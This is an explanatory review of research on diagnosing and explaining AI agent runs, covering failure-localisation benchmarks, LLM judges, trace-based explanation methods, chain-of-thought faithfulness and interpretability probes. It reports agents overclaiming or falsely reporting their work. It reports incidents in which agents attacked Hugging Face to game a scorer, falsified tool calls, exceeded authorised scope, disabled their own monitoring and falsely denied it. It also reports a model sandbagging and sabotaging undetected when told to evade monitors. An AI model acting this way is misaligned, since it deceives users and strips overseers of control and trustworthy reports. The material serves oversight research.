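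*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines location accuracy as the share of a system's reported errors that fall on a span the annotators marked. Missed errors don't lower the score, so a system that correctly locates one obvious error and misses five others would score 100%.

In another common test, Who&When, the task is to identify the single decisive mistake in a failed run by a team of agents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, gave 126 of these runs to eleven language models. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right step in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% when Zhao and colleagues ran them separately. All the models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence.

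More elaborate methods have not improved accuracy much. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards along the dependencies between steps. Its accuracy at finding the step responsible for a failure was 46% on runs by automatically assembled teams, but only 29% on runs by teams that people had designed. It named the responsible agent much more accurately (68% and 73%, respectively), so a developer might at least learn which component to inspect.

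Even the good scores may partly reflect how people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step without reading anything. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on their runs, because when an agent gives up, people by convention label the point where it stopped. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the rule did little better than chance. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI systems doing scientific work, has the opposite bias. Its first errors occur at the first step 68% of the time, so always guessing that step scores 68%.

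Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best fixed guess. The methods they tested did no better than that guess on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems clearly beat it on other data. An operator can't judge a claim like "80% accurate at finding the failing step" without knowing what a fixed guess would have scored on the same runs.

### What judges miss when they see only the outcome

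Many operators ask a language model, known as a judge, whether a run went well, without looking for the step that failed. The judge sees only the user's request and the agent's reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what this method misses at a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one fault each, made by editing one step of a correct run. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check, and the customer gets the same reply as in the correct run.

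The judge, a 14-billion-parameter open model from 2024, could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when the fault left the reply unchanged, because it was reading identical text. Across four types of such faults, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Counting only the faults it caught would therefore have suggested an ability it did not have. Its flags depended on the kind of request. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but it flagged correct runs in which the agent passed an ineligible request to a human only if the order had already been refunded.

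The same problem can arise when a judge has more information. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, a judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Because 90% of the runs had actually failed, it would have looked accurate, but its scores ranked successful runs above failed ones no better than chance.

When Mohammadi gave the 14-billion-parameter model the full trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But it was bad at checking the reply itself. When a fault added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, the model caught all 8 cases worded as an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three wordings. In one of the runs it passed, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although the trace mentioned no subscription.

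Planted faults were also easier to catch than natural ones. In 60 further runs, a language model drove the agent, and a rule-based checker found 13 runs faulty. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more and answered as if the matter were resolved. The judge that saw only the reply caught 11, but also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The sample is small and the models are old, but a judge of agent work evidently needs both the steps and the reply, with instructions to compare them.

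### The Sapienza method

Vineis and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome set out to explain an agent's run to the person who asked for it rather than to a developer. Their method turns the trace into a structured report, and then the report into a short narrative.

1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. It keeps what the agent wrote (reflections and tool inputs) apart from what the environment returned (tool outputs and errors).
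2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that somebody could check one by one.
3. For each requirement at each step, the model proposes whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. It also proposes whether any internal evidence (from the agent's own text) or external evidence (from the environment) supports it. Every proposal must point to particular entries in the log.
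4. Ordinary code discards proposals whose pointers lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check asks whether the cited entry really implies the requirement.
5. Code combines the three yes-or-no values into one of eight labels and notes what has changed since the previous step.
6. A language model writes the narrative, with instructions to use only what is in the report.

| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
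|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

Vineis and colleagues treat "ungrounded" and the three "missed" labels as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. Behaviour matches evidence in the other four cases, including the genuine gap, where the agent has no evidence and acts accordingly.

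The flight request has three requirements, which are a Thursday flight, an aisle seat, and no more than 100 dollars extra in total. After step 1, the agent's next action is to change the booking and pay, so it is treating the cost as settled. The log contains a fare difference of 85 dollars and a fee of 40 dollars, or 125 dollars in total, so no external entry implies that the cost is within the limit. If the agent wrote nothing about the cost, there is no internal evidence either, and the label is "ungrounded". The traveller should learn from the narrative that the agent paid without establishing that the change was within budget.

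Suppose the agent had written "85 dollars extra, within budget" in its notes before paying. That sentence implies the requirement, so the internal evidence would probably count as present and the label would become "self grounded", one of the four that signal no mismatch. But that evidence would be the agent's own mistake, so readers of these reports should check "self grounded" labels, at least where money is involved.

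The scheme also lacks a way to record evidence against a requirement, because it marks evidence only as satisfied or open. After step 2 the log contains a $125 charge, which proves that the agent broke the limit, but the label stays "ungrounded", just as it would if the log contained no prices. Vineis and colleagues say they don't aim to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

### How well the Sapienza method did

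The evaluation covers 548 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA and another benchmark, HotpotQA. The GAIA traces include 116 from TRAIL. For comparison, Vineis and colleagues had the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fill in the structured report in one go and, separately, write a narrative directly from the raw trace. The full method produced a report and a narrative for every trace. Direct narration failed on 99 traces even after 20 attempts each, partly because some traces were too long for the model.

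A human annotator wrote a reference report for each of 32 of the traces, which covered 12 questions. The fidelity score is the share of entries, one for each requirement at each step, that a generated report gets entirely right. An entry is wrong if it has any error in the status, the evidence, the label or the change since the last step. The full method scored 0.82, and the report written directly by the model scored 0.06.

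The gap is too large to be due to chance. But under such a strict rule, a report can be broadly right and still score zero, so the 74% of direct reports that scored zero weren't necessarily all wrong, and the gap doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. The annotator also used the method's own categories, which the method's code fills in automatically, while a small, cheap model has to apply them correctly at every step of a long log. A stronger model might narrow the gap. The full method's score also varied with the agent, from 0.90 for one that alternates reasoning and tool use to 0.64 on the TRAIL traces.

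People also preferred the method's narratives, giving 97% of them a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of the 26 direct narratives in the sample. A model judge, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, approved far more of the direct narratives than people did. Of the 23 that both rated, people approved 5 (22%) and the judge approved 19 (83%). The judge rejected only 3 of the 18 that people rejected. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but an operator who relied on this judge to screen explanations would have let most of the bad ones through.

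The judge had been too lenient, but it became more useful when it could compare a narrative with the method's structured report. It then flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. However, it was now too strict, and also rejected 20 of the 70 narratives that people had accepted.

The small human sample and narrow range of tasks limit how far the study's results carry over to other agents. The sample's 32 traces are less varied than they seem because they come from only 12 questions. All the tasks are question answering, which Vineis and colleagues chose because the goals are well defined. Unlike an agent that only looks things up, one that books flights or edits files can do harm that nobody thought to forbid. In the evaluation, the method derived its requirements from the user's request at the start of the run, so no requirement would have covered the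 flight agent also cancelling the traveller's hotel.

### Modelling an agent's strategy from many runs

The Sapienza method explains one run at a time, so an operator can't tell from it whether the agent always behaves that way. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) combines many traces into a single diagram of how the agent usually behaves. The researchers tested it on an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers to test their security, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines.

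A language model first replaces each command and its result with a general category, such as "query user information" or "discover an exploitable permission". It merges categories that mean the same thing, then relabels every run using the final list. The learning algorithm Alergia arranges the relabelled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states joined by arrows that are each labelled with the probability of that move.

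On one machine, the agent could discover a setting that let it run any command as administrator. The chain shows that it used the setting immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring first, a pattern that no single trace could reveal. The 30% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from at most 20 runs.

The full diagrams can be too large to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success, which made it clear that the crucial step was reading the history of past commands. Simplifying can also hide important steps. In another diagram, the reduction folded the reading of a particular text file into a block of general exploration.

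Indirect evidence suggests that the diagrams capture something real about the agent's behavior. When software used them to suggest one action at a time to a much smaller model, that model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, up from 1 of 60. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the diagrams, though they plan to run studies with users.

They also say they don't know exactly why the agent, after finding the permission it needed, often ran a further command to check its identity. Every method based on traces has this limit, because a trace shows what the agent did and what it had seen by then, but not what caused the choice. The flight trace shows the fee at step 0 and a payment at step 2. The agent may have overlooked the fee, assumed that the fare included it, or dropped it while shortening its notes, and each of these would need a different repair.

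Replaying a run with one change narrows the possible causes somewhat. If a developer puts the fee back into the agent's notes and the agent then stops before paying, the missing fee made the difference in that run, but the replay doesn't show why it was missing. Many traces also contain the agent's stated reasons, but the model generated those too, and they may leave out what drove the decision.

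## The agent's own account of its reasoning and actions

The flight agent could explain itself at three points. Before it starts, it may state a plan, such as finding Thursday's flights, comparing prices and changing the booking if the extra cost is under 100 dollars. While choosing an action, it writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which might include "85 dollars extra, within the limit, so pay". When it has finished, it sends the traveller a report. The same model writes all three, but they relate differently to its actions. An agent may have good reason to drop its plan if something unexpected happens. The reasoning trace can shape the action, because the model reads what it has already written before continuing. The final report can't have influenced any of the actions, because the agent writes it after the last one.

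Users normally read the agent's report, and often its plan, but seldom its full reasoning trace, which products often replace with a condensed version. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) had to extract normally hidden text to study the reasoning of models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can see more. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's internal monitoring covers whole runs, including the reasoning traces. Most research on faithfulness examines full traces, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the condensed version is faithful or includes what a user needs.

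### Testing whether the reasoning mentions the cause

Nobody can tell whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful just by reading it, so researchers add something to the prompt that might sway the answer and check whether the account mentions it. Suppose they ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then ask them again with a note saying that an expert favours a particular wrong option. The model switches to that option on 50 questions, and in 20 of those cases its reasoning trace mentions the note as a reason. The faithfulness rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The other 150 questions don't count because nothing suggests that the note affected the model's answers to them.

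Models' answers also vary between runs, so some of the 50 switches may have nothing to do with the note. If asking again without the note produces 5 such switches, the note probably caused about 45, and the rate is closer to 20 out of 45, or 44%.

The best-known result of this kind is from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well out of date. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a larger test on 12 more recent or comparable open reasoning models. They acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 answers that hints influenced (69.7%), with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

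DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8% in the second study, nearly double its rate in the first. Differences in the hints, the questions, the grading and perhaps the version of the model must account for much of the increase, so it does not show that reasoning traces have become far more faithful. Grading alone can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me*, Step-3.5-Flash scored 75.3% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the traces, but 96.0% under a two-stage grading procedure. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where a cue appears and how it reaches the model. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to an agent's faithfulness, because an agent picks up cues from instructions, web pages, tool outputs and its own notes.

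When a model fails to mention a hint, its trace may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. A model may also mention the hint but misdescribe how much it mattered.

In principle, the same test works on an agent's run. If deleting the stored note about high ratings stops most of the customer-service agent's refunds, a developer can check whether the original reasoning trace mentioned the note. But a long run is harder to test because it contains many more possible causes, and nobody has planted a known one to check.

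### How much of the reasoning has to be written down

Some researchers expect reasoning traces to be informative when a task is hard enough. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so it can complete a long chain of dependent steps only by writing some of them down and reading them back. An agent planning a journey with six connections would need to note which ones it had ruled out, and anyone reading the trace could see those notes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and thought monitoring this text was likely to work. It also found that real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them.

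Hint tests don't refute this view, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any intermediate steps. The Anthropic researchers found that traces were less faithful on harder questions, which is also compatible with the view. A hint lets the model skip the hard part, so even a difficult question doesn't require it to write out its reasoning.

The opposing view is that a model can leave out what matters or write reasons that had no effect. The strongest recent evidence for omission concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its reasoning trace is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform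 without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI saw no sign that Astra concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the first view would predict. But the range of tasks that a model can do with little written reasoning can grow. According to OpenAI passages quoted by the technology news site The Stack, Astra's traces are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, along with an improved ability to do tasks without first writing out the steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* similarly found that the total amount of reasoning written on mathematics problems varied greatly between models and that Astra's was compact, though its individual steps weren't unusually short. Shorter traces could mean that Astra takes fewer detours or that it does more of its reasoning without writing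 it down, where nobody can read it.

So METR's finding may be right for the models it examined but still need checking for each new one. Readers could also read too much into Astra's results, which come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reasoning text, some of the drop could come from traces that give a monitor less evidence.

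Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does. OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning traces during training, but it accidentally did so for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases, but said it would expect one if such grading put enough pressure on the reasoning.

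### What agents say, believe and do at poker

Omission is easier to test than rationalisation, in which an agent gives reasons that don't fit what it did or knew. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with private and shared cards. It suits this test because software can calculate the odds at every decision and compare them with what an agent writes.

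They collected three views of each decision:

1. What the agent says. Before acting, it writes a short rationale and fills in a structured record of its intended action, its assessment of the situation and the evidence it relied on.
2. What it believes about the other players. It keeps a numerical profile of each opponent's traits, such as aggressiveness and tolerance of risk, and updates the profile as play continues.
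3. What an auditor finds. A rule-based program and a language model each compare the agent's statements with its action and with the odds.

Before any shared cards appeared, the auditors classed most explanations as faithful. The share of rationalised explanations rose sharply once the cards were dealt and stayed at a similar level through the three later stages of betting. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

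This result is weaker than it may seem, because the audit tests whether explanations are consistent, not whether they give the real causes. "Rationalised" covers contradictions, implausible justifications and missing beliefs, so a poor player who bets on a hunch and says so could fall into that class while giving the true reason. The language-model auditors also became less reliable in the later stages, which may account for part of the change. Even overall, their scores for explanations correlated only moderately with the rule-based check, at 0.29 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rule-based check in that comparison looked only at the agent's decisions, so the two don't measure quite the same thing.

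The experiment on beliefs comes closer to a causal test. Wang and colleagues raised or lowered one number in an opponent's profile, left everything else unchanged and reran the decision, with 50 runs for each model and direction. The agents changed their action about a quarter of the time, and nearly nine tenths of those changes went in the expected direction. Because the software includes the profile in the agent's input, this shows that agents use the profile they are given, but not that it captures everything the model has worked out about an opponent.

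The profiles were also hard to compare across models. Different models soon ranked opponents similarly for aggressiveness, which is plain from the opponents' betting, but diverged on risk tolerance. An operator who reads "high risk" in two agents' notes can't assume it means the same thing in both.

Language models were 95% to nearly 100% accurate at judging whether an agent had over- or underestimated an opponent, but their finer scores ranged from close agreement with the opponent's behaviour to almost none. This suggests that they are more reliable auditors when asked for the direction of an error than for a finer score.

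### Final reports checked against the log

An agent's claims about its actions are much easier to check than its claims about its motives. If it writes that it read a file, the execution log shows whether it did. But an agent's own report need not draw on that log, whereas the narratives of Vineis and colleagues do.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running a test. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, when it had only checked their status. Neither agent was necessarily lying, since an agent may believe it has reached a state that it never verified.

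Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim when nothing obstructs them. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The prompts asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review, and put no pressure on it to exaggerate. Software then searched each log for the files the agent had looked at, and counted a file if even one line unique to it appeared.

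Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). A language model classified each report by comparing it with the list of files. The tasks also contained planted faults, so Smyth and colleagues could see the consequences of the gaps.

| Coverage and what the report said about it | Runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at every file | 366 | 32% |
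| Missed files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 77% |
| Missed files and did not mention the gap | 213 | 42% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Reports that disclosed a gap came with the most missed faults, but users could see from them that there was more to check. The last two rows, where the report disclosed no gap, are the dangerous cases and make up 80% of the incomplete reviews. At most 988 reports disclosed no gap, and 622 of those described incomplete reviews. So when a report disclosed no gap, the review was incomplete at least 63% of the time.

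The models' reports were misleading in different ways. When reviews were incomplete, Claude Opus 5's reports always either disclosed the gap (25 runs) or falsely stated that the review was complete (36 runs). Grok-4.6's reports seldom made a false claim (8 runs) but usually did not mention the unreviewed files (54 runs). Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna the highest, at 96%. Requiring agents to divide the work among subagents led them to look at more files overall, but when gaps remained, the reports still failed to disclose them 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

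Smyth and colleagues caution against applying these rates to agent work in general. They tested only five scenarios, and they made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful without checking that the work took place, but they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model and began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

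Reports from ordinary work contain fewer problems, but problems are still common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. An unsupported claim goes beyond the evidence but may still be true.

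They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. These cases lean towards errors that users notice, so the proportions may not hold for unnoticed ones. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, and the proposal that the user wanted updated hadn't changed. The flight agent's "within budget" would also count as an overstatement. Smaller groups of claims misreported a count or a test result, credited work to the wrong object or version, or presented a guess about a cause as established.

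After an objection, the median case took three more user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and almost 13 minutes.

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine of their final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of contradiction among them could still be above one in ten, but the difference makes sense if agents have more to gain from overstating their work than from understating it. A user short of time should probably check claims of completion first.

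Software can do part of that checking. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the log, guided by their categories of error. Their detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the list had a "Load more" button. Only the detector caught the error. The researchers scored both methods against their own labels, so an independent test might produce lower figures. The difference still suggests that a reviewer, human or machine, does better with specific things to look for.

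### Inferring motives in the Hugging Face break-in

Reasoning traces are most useful for understanding an agent's motives, which a log of its actions doesn't fully show. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

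The agents' reasoning suggests that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the program that scored the test and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, though METR found the two motives hard to separate. Many of the agents had, by mistake, received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Their actions fit this account, since most of their joint activity before the attack was aimed at fooling the scorer. An investigator with only the log of the break-in could easily have concluded that the agents mainly wanted to steal the answers, and a developer might then have concentrated on protecting those.

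The traces are also evidence that the agents did not innocently misunderstand the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the samples METR examined, agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended, and none had concluded that the attack was part of the task.

That candour may depend on whether agents expect someone to read their reasoning. The agents tried to make their actions look legitimate to the scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. METR suspects that OpenAI's practice of not training on reasoning traces contributed to this.

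At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All those that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. An execution trace is normally the evidence for checking an agent's account, but here the agents had tampered with some of that evidence.

METR had too much text to read itself, so it delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make the deception clear. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. The 60% and 30% are therefore best read as rough estimates. Sol also found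 very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but this is even weaker evidence because agents could have had that aim without writing it down.

Readers outside OpenAI can check even less. To protect its intellectual property, the company let METR publish no more than thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so some of the published quotations are paraphrases.

### A false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an agent carrying out a repair on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a chat history as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's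 connection to the monitoring system to match a model version, then told the user that it had not done so.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI presumably learned this from their reasoning traces. If so, the second agent's reasoning was more informative than the answer it gave when a user asked it directly.

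The false answer alone doesn't show whether the agent had lost track of the change, didn't regard it as removing the monitor, or was trying to conceal it. ABC News reports that OpenAI considers "benign" over-persistence a possible explanation but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. It plans to test for the second possibility because evasion would call for different training from a habit of taking instructions too literally.

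The user could have discovered that the answer was wrong without settling that question, by comparing the program before and after the move and seeing that the monitor was gone.

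## Explanations from inside the model

A reasoning trace might explain the OpenAI agent's false denial, if the model wrote down enough of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to develop ways to monitor the model's internal computations.

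A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists for earlier tokens too. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

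When the flight agent reads about the 40-dollar fee, its activations probably contain information about the fee's amount and purpose. Nobody decided in advance which numbers would hold that information, so researchers have to find it. They can turn activations into a score for one property, a list of concepts or a written description. These results are only correlations at first, so researchers test for a causal link by changing the activations and checking whether the model behaves differently.

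### Probes

A probe reads one chosen property from an activation. In its 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a probe for whether the model represents its situation as a test. A simple probe of this kind takes four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with one of each pair presenting it as a test.
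2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the test prompts. The result is a list of numbers, v.
4. For a new activation h, multiply the matching numbers in h and v and add up the products. A total above some threshold raises an alarm.

This property matters in real investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An agent that still believed the systems were simulated made a different mistake from one that had realised they were real.

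A high score shows that the activation resembles those from the test prompts. But the probe may only be reacting to the word "test", or the information may have no effect on what the agent does. Researchers check this by steering, which means replacing h with h + αv while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic suppressed similar test-related patterns in an early version of Mythos Preview during simulated safety tests. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while steering with random patterns had smaller effects or no clear effect. Recognising tests had probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

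### Why an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a probe for "the agent believes this is a test" is 95% accurate in both directions. It raises an alarm on 95% of turns (a turn is one reply by the model) where the agent has the belief, and on 5% of turns where it doesn't. If the belief is present on a share p of all turns, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

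For 10,000 turns, this gives:

| Turns with the belief | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The probe is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row it has 9,900 chances to raise a false alarm and only 100 to raise a correct one. A probe that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate there. The imbalance may be even greater in ordinary use. Using a different internal method, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on only 7 of about 2,700 turns from its own coding sessions. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the 95%-accurate probe's alarms would be correct.

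Long runs add to the problem because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. If errors on different turns were independent, at least one alarm would go off in 92% of 50-turn runs in which the agent never had the belief.

The accuracy figure measures only agreement with the researchers' own labels, because researchers know which prompts they wrote as tests but can't observe what a model believes. Anthropic found its real probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the other method.

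### Features and circuits

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of reusable parts, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers representing one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. For any one input, training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so the output is a short list of active features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking at which words the feature makes more likely. They test its causal effect, again, by strengthening or suppressing it.

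Anthropic used features to monitor Mythos Preview during training. Software flagged transcripts in which a feature related to a concept such as deception was unusually active, using a threshold that only 1% of comparison transcripts would exceed. Claude then grouped the results and discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and staff reviewed the most worrying groups. This process uncovered a run in which the model searched the file system for the files that determined its score. Several stages of review are one way to reduce false alarms, although each stage can also discard a real problem.

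A circuit shows how features combine to produce an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace part of the model with a network of features, run it on a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They then drop the weak connections to get a graph. In one example, a model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and correctly added "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words to the output through features for that word's initial. When the researchers altered features to test their graphs, the later features and outputs mostly changed as predicted.

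For a small research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. Corrections make the two agree exactly on any single prompt, but the replacement may still compute the answer differently. The graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one token to another. This omission matters for the flight agent, where the question is why the fee didn't influence the decision to pay.

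### Decoders that describe activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but does not directly reward the description for being true. After training, the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

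To test whether a description captures something that affects the model's output, the researchers edit it, rebuild activations from both versions, and steer the model with the difference. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a scoring rule that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the decoder's descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect. The edit did not include any claim that odd numbers were better, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

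Decoders also produce invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one decoder's output named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Invented claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations, because readers can't check them against the text.

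According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The contrast is informative, but the percentages don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens gives a sign, so sampling a different number of tokens would change the percentages. The decoder also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

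### What internal evidence has added to agents' traces

Anthropic's interpretability researchers now help investigate real incidents. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines one in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The most detailed accounts of evidence from inside a model concern Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic selected these cases from its own models, often early versions, so they don't show how often such evidence is useful.

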